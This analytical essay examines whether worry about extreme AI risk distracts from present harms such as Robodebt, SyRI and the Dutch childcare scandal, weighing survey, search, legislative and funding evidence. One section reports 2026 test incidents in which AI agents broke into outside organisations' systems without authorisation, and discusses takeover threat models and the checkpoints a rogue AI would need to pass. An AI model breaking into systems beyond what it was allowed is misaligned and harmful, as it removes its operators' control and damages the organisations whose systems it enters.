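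They also extend the third premise to money, writing that speculation about future disasters "redirects attention and resources" away from concrete harms. As evidence, they cite US$336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. They give no comparable total for work on present harms and do not show that this money would otherwise have gone to such work. They name no welfare case, so by 2025 the most developed argument about priorities no longer relied on the cases that earlier writers had used to support it.

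Their colleague Kayser-Bril (2026) argues more aggressively in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to make present harms look small, whereas tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He grants that the executives probably never agreed on this in secret, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked. Even if he were right about every executive's motives, that would not show that the risk is unreal.

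Amnesty's latest demand, made on 11 June 2026, is for a ban on AI risk profiling in policing, migration and welfare, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*. Amnesty makes this demand without comparing present harms with any others. It argues that better engineering cannot fix these systems, because the data needed to predict whether a particular person will commit fraud do not exist. Developers instead use proxies, measurable things that stand in for what they want to predict, and these tend to pick out people the authorities already suspect. Alexander Laufer, an Amnesty researcher in the Netherlands, considers a neutral risk profile "impossible" because data about people are never objective.

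Amnesty lists the Netherlands and Australia among the countries that have used such technology for fraud investigations and debt recovery. The ban would cover the Dutch childcare model and, most likely, SyRI. It would not have stopped Robodebt, because that software made no predictions about people.

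## Does worry about extreme AI risk take attention away from harms like these?

The third premise of the present-harm argument, often called the distraction claim, is that attention and money spent on extreme risk are taken away from harms like Robodebt. Many opponents have denied this factual claim with no better evidence than campaigners had for asserting it. It can be checked, but extreme risk might displace present harms in public concern, news coverage, the time of legislators and officials, or funding, and these can change independently. For example, a ministry could shelve a bill on automated decisions in the same year that voters became more worried about such decisions. The evidence is best on public concern and weakest on how legislators and officials spend their time, which probably matters most to people on benefits.

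### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people from the online research panel Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

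One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in subject. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. In the second, they judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they answered all three questions.

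The existential headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. They moved as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
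|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column shows how easily chance could produce a change that large, after a correction for testing many hypotheses (the researchers had registered 69 in advance). The only clear result, by the usual threshold of 0.05, is a rise in concern about immediate harms. The one fall, in the second study, is the largest change on the ten-point scales but narrowly misses the threshold. It did not recur in the third study, so it may well have been chance. But half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so nobody repeated the test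 in Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit.

The paper's title is firmer than these numbers justify. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of the results. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

The experiment has two limits. Five headlines in one sitting are much less exposure than months of news. Participants also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate every risk highly, whereas a minister who can introduce only one bill has to prioritise. The experiment shows that people can worry about two things at once, but the campaigners were mostly complaining about institutions that have to choose.

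Google searches give a rougher measure of public interest. In a review of the evidence in late 2023, Erich Grunewald compared searches for 14 topics, organisations and people associated with AI ethics before and after the alarm of spring 2023. Interest in 11 of them rose, including "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias". Several prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on his review.

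A general boom in AI could have lifted all these searches and hidden some displacement, so Grunewald also estimated the effect of interest in extreme risk with interest in AI held constant. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extreme risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, and a fall of 0.3 for "copyright". It also went with a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics" (95 per cent interval −0.24 to −0.02). That effect is small but in the direction the critics predicted, and in his summary he mentions only copyright as a possible exception.

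His method assumes that no unmeasured influence affects both kinds of search, which he concedes is unlikely. A newspaper investigation or a new product could easily affect both. Readers who replied to him mostly argued about the critics' motives, which have no bearing on whether displacement happens. One thought that extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike, did not fit the views of people who see AI as an instrument of oppression. Others answered that the same critics take catastrophic climate change seriously.

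### Press coverage

There is less research on the press. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three academics sorted them by the kind of risk at the centre of the argument. Thirty-one centred on a concrete, short-term risk, such as unreliable facial recognition by the police. Only 11 were mainly about hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 had no risk at their core. Both kinds of risk piece became more common after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but pieces about short-term risks increased much faster. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none of the 11 pieces about hypothetical or existential risks.

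In February 2023 one of the researchers, Moa Johansson, co-wrote a newspaper piece whose title translates roughly as "Scares about AI hide the real problems". A colleague coded it to avoid a conflict of interest. Pieces like this suggest one way fear of extreme risk could increase coverage of present harms, since people write about the harms to object to the fear.

But opinion pages in one country are a narrow sample, and editors choose news stories differently from opinion pieces. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch thought that reporting on the Bletchley summit, in Britain and abroad, had largely repeated the organisers' emphasis on the most advanced systems. His *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* gives no count of articles, so this is one observer's impression. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that studies of AI news have generally paid little attention to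 risks.

### Legislative time

Grunewald looked at what American politicians did in the months after the alarm over extreme AI risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy. If extreme risk had taken over the agenda, we would expect these subjects to have received less attention.

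Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) made a much larger count in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They used a language model to record which risks were discussed in 684 federal documents on AI, both enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026. Unfair discrimination came up in 87 documents, of which 37 set out measures in any detail. AI pursuing its own goals against human ones came up in 38, of which 10 did.

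The apparently large lead for present harms depends on which topics count as extreme risk. AI with dangerous capabilities came up in 123 documents, and if that topic is included, as many safety advocates would include it, extreme risk comes out ahead. Security flaws in AI systems came up in 332 documents, far more than either side's main concerns, so if any topic is taking attention from the others, it is probably cybersecurity.

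These are counts of documents, so a bill that dies in committee counts as much as a law that Congress worked on for a year. Hung and colleagues also don't compare the periods before and after spring 2023, so their figures show how much attention each subject received but not whether one subject took attention from another.

### Money

The best evidence on funding comes from charitable grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League US$570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's alarm about extreme AI risk, it gave the group US$1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from US$1 million over three years to US$1.1 million over two years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than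 US$200 million for work on current harms, without saying when they would pay it.

Grunewald, who collected these figures, points out that grants take months to arrange, so a change of priorities in spring might not have shown by August. The recipients might also have received more without the pause letter. Still, the figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely.

Marsh, one of the critics, compares the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in 2022 with the roughly €2 million a year from the European AI & Society Fund, a main source of money for civil society groups working on AI. The gap shows a large difference in power, but companies lobby about many things, and Marsh doesn't say how much of the €113 million concerned extreme risk. A funder that had moved money from present harms to extreme risk would be better evidence that one draws resources from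 the other, but neither Marsh nor Loi and colleagues identify one.

### The claim as a formal argument

Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, tried to state the distraction claim precisely enough to test its logic. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
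- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist in future.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

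They accept that investment grew enormously, with funding for generative AI reaching US$25.2 billion in 2023, but think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extreme risk. They agree that AI executives are prominent, but point out that executives in other industries are too, and that tobacco and energy companies gained their influence by playing risks down. On the third effect, they note that companies often respond to present harms because these hurt the brand. For example, Google took its image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. On the fourth, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

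They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may help with present harms but not with existential ones.

Their case against the first two effects is convincing. Their case against the fourth is weaker, because the legislature had already passed the bill that Newsom vetoed. The veto shows that concern about catastrophic risk did not prevail, but the critics worry about the hours that legislators and their staff had already spent on the bill. The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest route to distraction. Even without hype or scheming executives, an office with a fixed number of staff can assign them to a new subject.

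Swoboda and colleagues rely largely on Grunewald for evidence that attention to present harms has not declined, so the two are not independent sources. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's coauthors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's examples, most of which are sound.

### What this says about welfare automation

None of these studies examines welfare automation separately, and some would miss a case like Robodebt. Hung and colleagues found public administration mentioned in 392 of their 684 documents, more than half, which suggests that American officials think about the government's own use of AI. But their collection covers documents specifically about AI and usually leaves out general laws. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and broke a general law, the Social Security Act. A legislature could debate for months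 how an agency may calculate debts without producing a document that such a collection would include.

Robodebt, SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had all come to light by early 2021, when hardly any government had extreme AI risk on its agenda, so worry about that risk can't explain why they happened or why they lasted. Robodebt didn't lack attention either, since newspapers were attacking it almost three years before the government gave it up.

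This doesn't settle what has happened since 2023. Australia has kept dealing with Robodebt, through the Royal Commission's report, the corruption findings and the second settlement. But inquiries and courts follow their own timetables, and a summit on AI is unlikely to change them. The rules for the next automated system are easier to postpone, because ministers and officials have to find time to write them.

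Budgets are one way to look for this effect. Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (July 2026) compares the funding of public bodies set up to test advanced AI. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. Canada has allocated around A$50 million over five years, and Singapore spends about A$11 million a year. The UK allocated far more, around A$460 million, in its 2025 spending review.

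The Australian institute's budget is tiny for a national government. Running the payment scheme for the second Robodebt settlement may cost up to A$60 million, about twice the institute's budget for four years. It is hard to believe that funding the institute has left other work short of money. Such displacement is more plausible in the UK, where the sum is many times larger.

Not all of this money goes to extreme risk. The Australian institute's head, Kate Conroy, also plans to work on immediate harms, especially those affecting marginalised people, and one of the institute's three tasks is to support existing regulators. Weatherall herself thinks the institute may need more money and also wants new laws against online harms, so she evidently does not see the two as competing.

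A direct test would compare the budgets of AI safety institutes over time with those of bodies that deal with automated decisions about individuals, such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman or the Dutch Data Protection Authority. If a regulator's budget shrank as an institute's grew, and treasury papers linked the two, that would be good evidence for the distraction claim. A gap between the budgets would not be enough, because governments were underfunding regulators long before they had these institutes.

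Slow legislation also doesn't show by itself that worry about extreme AI risk takes attention away from harms like Robodebt. The Robodebt commissioner's recommendations on automated decision-making came only weeks after the public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A long wait for such laws would support the claim if ministers had moved the responsible officials to work on advanced AI, but not if the delay was caused by an election, the cost, or a department's resistance to supervision.

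### The critics' best reply

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object that what matters is who decides what governments discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the survey experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* rejects the distraction claim as a general rule but grants that focus can be limited in politics.

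Their best example is the Bletchley summit. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to extreme risk and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise harms such as bias, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. This division is reasonable if those harms are in fact dealt with elsewhere. Marsh, who names decisions about welfare claimants among the neglected harms, doubts they will be without help. He argues that extreme risk already had the backing of rich organisations and eager journalists, so the government should have supported people who had neither. He also thinks that addressing the harms he lists requires only respect for existing rights, not new science, which makes them a dull subject for a summit.

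Loi and colleagues report that in 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access to the Senate. It would also be evidence that this access drew attention away from other harms if someone showed which subjects the senators dropped or never took up as a result.

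Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* comes closest to explaining how worry about extinction could displace attention to other harms. Institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a vivid subject can draw in everyone at once. It also concedes that talk of extinction could bring policymakers to AI safety, and that some of them might then take an interest in duller problems. Which effect is larger depends on the office, and none of the studies above measured it. Researchers could do so by comparing the committee hours and staff given to each subject before and after spring 2023 in the departments that write the rules for automated welfare decisions.

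## What does the argument from present harms leave out?

Even if worry about extreme risk does not distract from present harms, the rest of the present-harm argument could still be right. Robodebt and SyRI support parts of it, but they also raise problems that the 2023 campaign texts did not address.

### Was Robodebt a failure of technology?

It is hard to put much blame on Robodebt's software, which divided annual income by 26. Paul Henman, a sociologist at the University of Queensland, titled a 2025 article *Robodebt Cultures and Useful Idiots: Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure*. The legal scholar Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites the article for the view that the fault lay in an "overly responsive" public service culture, in which officials were too eager to give ministers what they wanted. The Australian Public Service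 Commission reached a similar conclusion: "Ultimately it is about the culture and leadership of the agencies."

*A failure of artificial intelligence* (Graycar and Masters, 2021) quotes an email from the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel: "The problem with Robodebt was the policy, not the technology." He thought the software had done its job very effectively, but that the job was daft.

Carney had already made a similar argument in *The Automated Welfare State* (2023). Australia's welfare agency had long used computers, and he thinks they protected claimants from the worst mistakes while the agency was losing experienced staff. "Automation as such has not been the issue," he writes. He blames a rush to put everything online, and failures of governance, design, ethics and law.

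His comparisons with other countries make this more convincing. In Sweden's student welfare programme, case officers explained differences in students' yearly income and let them correct errors immediately. In the United States, a federal rule required states to automate checks on paid carers for disabled people. Arkansas chose an app that recorded a breach when a carer left the property to run an errand. Virginia, under the same rule, exempted people who directed their own care.

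The effect of a biased prediction depends on how it is used. A Flemish tool for predicting long-term unemployment was 2.6 times as likely to wrongly rate jobseekers as high-risk if they were born abroad. Carney points out that a high-risk rating helps people if it gets them voluntary training and hurts them if it forces them onto a punitive work scheme.

A government can also misapply welfare law to a whole group without software. In the 1970s the Commonwealth refused some people unemployment payments over the summer, until the next school year began. The High Court ruled on that practice within months, in 1977.

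If Henman and Carney are right, Robodebt is a better argument for reforming welfare law and administration than for any AI policy. Carney uses an Australian Senate committee's definition of AI, which covers systems that produce predictions or decisions "without explicit programming". Programmers wrote out Robodebt's rule in full, so a law using that definition would not have covered it. Carney considers it "a stretch" even to call the scheme automated decision-making.

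The obvious remedies are legal and administrative. Officials should have to prove a debt before demanding the money, and when an appeal succeeds, the department should correct every other debt of the same kind. Tribunals corrected only one in 2,000 robodebts.

Carney tests this by imagining a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and another that uses machine learning or a large language model. He doubts that either would have ended without a change of government under the legal system that existed before the Royal Commission, because the courts had stopped Robodebt only on a point of law. He thinks the reforms since then have restored adequate ways for individuals to complain, but do little about the deeper causes of harm to large groups. The government could also still keep secret how such a scheme works.

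People draw opposite lessons from the fact that Robodebt was not AI. A commentator in GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* uses it to defend AI in government and calls much of the fear baseless. *Anti-corruption (and mismanagement) in the age of AI and algocracy* uses it to warn that corruption and mismanagement with real AI might be much worse than Robodebt. The scheme provides no evidence about how more capable software would behave, so it can't settle the disagreement.

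Critics of digital welfare can correctly reply that automation made Robodebt's scale possible. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the department would have needed about 43 years to review the 866,857 mismatches in its first plan. Carney himself lists the speed and scale of harm among the special dangers of automating welfare decisions. InnovationAus reports that the Royal Commission considered the automation of decisions in Robodebt "a massive systemic failure". The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) warns against treating automation as a "silver bullet" for complex problems without human oversight.

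They can also say that automation gave officials an excuse for not knowing. In *Ignoring harm, saving face*, Hannah and Botterill use evidence given to the Royal Commission to argue that strategic ignorance, the deliberate avoidance of inconvenient knowledge, helped sustain the scheme. An officer who opened a file would have seen the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight, but the software raised the debt without anyone having to open it. Still, automation did not stop senior officials from reading the legal advice and public complaints they had.

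Clarke and colleagues consider policy and technology together, studying the software along with its political sponsors, its users and the people it affected. This seems the most sensible approach, since the unlawful rule made the debts false and automation let the government send out hundreds of thousands of them. But it leads to controls on mass decisions by government, whatever software the government uses, which would cover many spreadsheets as well as some AI.

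### Did anyone have to prove that SyRI had injured them?

The first premise, that the harm is documented, fits SyRI poorly. The Hague District Court (2020) declared the claims of the two writers who had joined the lawsuit inadmissible, because they had offered no facts to suggest that SyRI had processed data about them in particular. The legislation allowed the state to use almost anyone's data, but the court did not consider that enough.

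The court heard three civil rights organisations that act in the general interest, and an association that defends the privacy of psychotherapists' patients. The association only had to show that SyRI's data might concern such patients, not that SyRI had harmed any of them.

The judges in the SyRI case were reviewing the legislation itself and had no proven victim in front of them. Both parties accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued about whether the state could justify it. The state lost mainly because of SyRI's secrecy, and the judges could say only that the system might discriminate.

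The court's reasoning was precautionary. It acted on a danger that nobody had measured, and it expected the state, which had created the danger, to show that the danger was under control. OpenGlobalRights notes that the court gave the state a special responsibility because governments were rapidly introducing new technologies that could have very serious consequences for privacy.

The SyRI ruling is awkward for anyone who cites it but also demands documented harm before governments act. If the court was right to stop SyRI partly because of what it might do, then the absence of victims so far is not enough to dismiss fears about more advanced AI.

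One reply is that SyRI's harm had already happened. Privacy First, one of the claimants, said that SyRI infringed the privacy of everyone whose data it analysed, including people it never flagged. This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, and it could apply to many people. The court records 22 projects that used SyRI or its precursors between 2008 and 2014, and five SyRI projects from 2015 onwards.

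When campaigners talk about documented harm, they usually mean injuries like a false debt or an eviction. An unjustified analysis of someone's records is a different sort of injury, though with SyRI it could have led to the kind campaigners mean. Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020) describes how officials might follow up a report with a home visit or a hearing to prepare sanctions. The judgment did not depend on showing that anyone had unfairly faced such a follow-up.

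A better reply is that SyRI was a real system used in named neighbourhoods, and the state could have answered many of the judges' questions by disclosing its risk model. Fears about much more capable AI partly concern systems that nobody has built, so a court would have less to examine. It can be reasonable to require more evidence for precautions as the danger becomes more remote.

Welfare agencies already take precautions about particular products. Australia's disability insurance agency abandoned a chatbot called Nadia after a pilot, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. The system needed data from many real clients to become accurate, and the agency feared that a single wrong decision could disrupt someone's ability to live normally.

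### What would a fair comparison need?

Robodebt's harm is thoroughly documented, but this alone does not show that governments should deal with such harms first. A law passed now can only prevent future schemes like Robodebt, which, like the harms that AI safety researchers worry about, haven't happened yet. The comparison is therefore between two future harms, though we know much more about what another Robodebt would look like.

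At its simplest, the benefit of a measure is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the measure reduces the harm's probability. The benefit also depends on existing effort, since extra work usually achieves more where little has been done.

| What the comparison needs | Another scheme like Robodebt | Catastrophe from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Well documented | Possibly everyone alive; the cases provide no evidence |
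| Probability | Above zero, but the cases give no rate | Personal estimates; the cases provide no evidence |
| How far action helps | Partly known from lawsuits and later reforms | Mostly unknown |
| What is already being done | Known for Australia, and incomplete | Partly known, but not from the cases |

The cases fill the first row of the Robodebt column best, though even there the figures differ. The court counted about 433,000 people with wrongful debts, while Carney, citing the Royal Commission, gives 526,000 people and 794,000 debts. The next row is much harder to fill. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show that rich democracies can harm their own citizens in this way, but people cite these cases because they went badly wrong, so they don't show what share of automated welfare schemes fail.

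SyRI is encouraging evidence of how far action helps, because a lawsuit ended it before anyone had counted victims. Robodebt is less encouraging, since litigation took years to stop it. Carney reports that Australia has already largely completed the commission's repairs to its accountability bodies.

The expected benefit of research to prevent a catastrophe depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much it reduces the risk, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance of another Robodebt in the next decade, with wrongful debts for 433,000 people, is 20 per cent, and a new law would halve it. The law would then spare 433,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 43,300 people, on average, from a wrongful debt. Suppose also that a research programme reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. It would save 800,000 lives on average if it reduced that chance by one in 10,000,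 but only 80 if the reduction were one in 100 million.

A wrongful debt is not the same as a death, so comparing even these totals requires a further judgement. But the result of the second calculation varies by a factor of 10,000, depending on a number that nobody can measure. Someone who wants to put present harms first could reasonably prefer the intervention whose effects are easier to predict, which is a different argument from saying that the harm is documented.

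Noema's essay against making extinction a global priority objects to one version of this arithmetic. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. The essay compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. It adds that an asteroid could also wipe us out, but governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so unlikely.

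This is a good objection to arguments that rely on infinite losses, but the calculation above uses a finite one. The asteroid example also depends on astronomers knowing the odds fairly well. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so the sceptics' low estimate is a personal judgement too.

A more basic objection is that such sums hide who bears the harm and who does the counting. Robodebt is a good example because the government justified it with a sum. Graycar and Masters cite the agency's own calculations for 2016 to 2019, in which it recovered A$785 million at a cost of A$606 million, a net gain of A$179 million. The government later had to refund most of the money. The agency, which did the accounts itself, also left out recipients' time and worry.

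Carney discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Sylvia Lu to base AI regulation on harms instead of risks. Lu argues that this makes it easier to notice damage that is widespread, intangible and made up of many small injuries. A British study that Carney quotes lists extra time and effort, mental stress, lost reputation and lost rights among the harms of online welfare systems. These burdens tend to fall hardest on people with the least money and the least experience of dealing with officials. Losing A$500 can mean missing a rent payment, so a total in dollars understates the harm.

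The objection is right about how governments calculate harms and benefits, and it is a strong reason to record who would suffer and to let those people challenge the figures. But it doesn't remove the need to compare harms, and if nobody records the reasons for a choice, the people who lose out will find it even harder to contest. The objection doesn't always favour present harms either, because a catastrophe caused by a few AI companies would also fall on people who had no say in what those companies did, including people on benefits.

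### Is extreme risk still speculative?

When critics called the danger of losing control of AI "speculation" in 2023, the people worried about it had mostly arguments and laboratory results to support them. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation during tests.

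People who fear extreme risk say that AI systems will take harmful actions nobody asked for, that people may be unable to stop them, and that this could end in extinction. The word "speculative" no longer fits all three claims, because the 2026 incidents are direct evidence for the first. The incidents don't show that people would be unable to stop more capable systems, and extinction is still a forecast about events unlike any on record.

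Noema's essay, published well before these incidents, argues that a rogue AI would have to pass several "checkpoints" before it could wipe us out, and that each would give people a warning and a chance to intervene. For example, an AI could do without us only after companies had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Governments would also have to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction before it could use them by itself. By this measure the risk has changed little, since a break-in at a software company does not take an AI past any of these checkpoints.

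But the essay also lists cybersecurity among "existing risks, not hypothetical ones". So the break-ins belong with present harms, even though many people who fear extreme risk see them as early evidence for their view. Whether someone calls them a security failure or a sign of worse to come depends on what they expect more capable agents to do.

Robodebt makes the checkpoints less reassuring. They protect us only if the people in charge notice a warning and act on it, and Robodebt ran for years despite legal advice and public criticism. Critics who think institutions behaved this badly over welfare debts have little reason to trust other institutions to stop in time when the profits are much larger.

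Critics can reply that the 2026 incidents, too, are failures of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build these agents, decided how to test them and did not contain them properly. On this view, "rogue AI" is a flattering name for negligence, and the remedy is to hold the companies responsible.

Critics who argue from present harms are right about who is responsible. But Robodebt's software did what officials had told it to do, whereas nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Replacing the managers or rewriting the policy would have ended Robodebt. A company with careful managers would still need a way to know what its agents will do when they have a chance to go beyond their instructions, which is partly a technical problem.

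The reply also weakens the claim that work on advanced AI would do little for people on benefits. If the agent incidents also came from institutions, some of that work is making powerful organisations open their systems to inspection and stop when something goes wrong. The claimants in the SyRI case wanted much the same from the Dutch state.

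## How do AI safety advocates use the same cases?

AI safety advocates rarely mention Robodebt, SyRI or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The two clearest examples are articles from mid-2023, one citing the Dutch scandal and one about Robodebt. A few later papers on AI discuss one of the cases in a sentence or two, and an Australian charity has cited the Robodebt Royal Commission in a policy submission.

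### The common-cause argument

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, make the more careful of the two arguments. Both are academics who had volunteered to help write the one-sentence statement on extinction risk and collect signatures for it. Their article, which TIME magazine published that August, answers the complaint they had heard most often, that the statement distracts from present harms. They reply that present harms and extreme risks have the same root causes, so people should tackle them together. This is the common-cause argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

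1. AI systems already do serious harm, sometimes to very large numbers of people.
2. Much of this harm has two causes. Nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition and weak accountability push organisations to use them without enough safety checks.
3. AI systems will become much more capable. Geoffrey Hinton, whom they cite, thinks AI could broadly overtake human thinking within five to 20 years.
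4. The same pressures will lead organisations to hand these systems more and more control over production, management and the armed forces.
5. If the systems still don't behave as intended, they could pursue goals at odds with humanity's, and marginalise people or wipe them out.
6. Work on the two causes would therefore reduce both kinds of harm, and treating the two as rivals makes that work harder.

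The Dutch case supports the first two steps. Brauner and Chan cite it to show scale, since the tax authority's false accusations pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. They also cite it as an example of an organisation replacing human judgement with AI "in the name of efficiency".

They are right about the scale but oversimplify the cause. They write that the authority accused families on the basis of AI risk profiles, but don't mention the all-or-nothing repayment rule or the separate anti-fraud team. Officials still reviewed the applications that the model ranked highest. Efficiency was only part of the motive, because politicians were demanding toughness after the 2013 fraud. Of the pressures in the second step, weak accountability fits the case, but competition doesn't, because a tax authority can't lose customers to a rival.

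To illustrate the design problem, AI safety advocates use a different case, an American health algorithm that was supposed to allocate care according to need but used the cost of care as a proxy. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the health system has spent $8,000 on a white patient and $5,000 on a Black patient. An algorithm that ranks them by cost gives the Black patient lower priority. This example matters more to the argument than the Dutch case, because safety researchers fear that a much more capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal in the same way.

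Even if the causes are the same, the sixth step doesn't necessarily follow. Crowded housing helps both measles and tuberculosis spread, so better housing would reduce both, but a measles vaccine does nothing about tuberculosis. Similarly, a law requiring officials to prove a debt before collecting it would help people on benefits but do little about an AI system that evades its operators' control. Brauner and Chan accept that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, but they don't estimate how much the two overlap. The strength of their reply to the distraction claim depends on that overlap, because money spent on something only one side needs may still come at the other's expense.

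They compare AI to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and natural disasters now while trying to prevent worse weather later. The comparison is fair as a point about addressing present and future harms together. But climate scientists can measure how burning fuel contributes to present and future damage, while steps 3 to 5 are forecasts about AI, and the childcare scandal provides no evidence for them.

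Safety advocates who make this argument still concede a lot to critics of digital welfare, who think institutions are the problem. If weak accountability is one cause of extreme risk, technical research alone won't remove that risk, and some of the work needed to reduce it is the kind that campaigners for benefit claimants already do.

### Robodebt as "misaligned" AI

The Australian news site Crikey published an article on Robodebt in the days before the Royal Commission reported on 7 July 2023. It calls the scheme an example of what can go wrong "when AI ambitions are misaligned". It argues that engineers have made machines far better at optimising for a goal but have made much less progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to support human goals. It calls for governments to invest in alignment, safety and regulation, and criticises an Australian discussion paper from June 2023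 for proposing little more than a voluntary code of conduct. The article borrows the AI safety side's main technical idea to discuss a present harm, and does not mention extinction.

The article wrongly describes Robodebt as "a program trained used by the Australian Taxation Office". A reader's comment underneath quotes an earlier wording, in which Robodebt was "a machine-learning program trained to use large-scale datasets" from the tax office. Someone apparently edited this in haste, removing "machine-learning" but leaving "trained", and attributed the scheme to the wrong agency in the process. Robodebt was not trained on anything, and the tax office only supplied data. Centrelink, the welfare agency, did the averaging, as *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* (Lazarus, 2023) had explained that March.

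Other Australian publications made similar mistakes. QLS Proctor, a magazine for Queensland lawyers, treated Robodebt as AI to argue that the technology industry must answer for what it builds, although Robodebt was a government scheme. RMIT's press notice *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* offered journalists "experts in AI bias". One of them, Nataliya Ilyushina, compared the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that AI will be too capable to control. LSJ, another legal magazine, correctly stated that "there is no AI in Robodebt".

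Most of Crikey's commenters also objected to the label, and one explained why it should bother people who worry about advanced AI. If all software counts as AI, the reader wrote, people may overlook the extra risks that only real AI poses.

More seriously, the article uses "misalignment" in two senses. It first means a gap between the state's administration and democratic values, and later a gap between what a machine does and what people want from it. A government can have the first gap without the second if its software carries out a bad policy exactly as intended. Technical alignment research addresses only the second gap.

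The article's own ending suggests that Robodebt was the first kind of problem, since it calls the scheme a decision to use "a powerful deterrent" against vulnerable people. Graycar and Masters go further, writing that the process was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise people on benefits. In Jacobin, Dite describes the Australian welfare system as punitive by design. If they are right, better-aligned software would have done the same damage. A defender of the article could answer that the official purpose was to recover genuine overpayments and that the software failed at this, so averaged income may simply have been a bad proxy.

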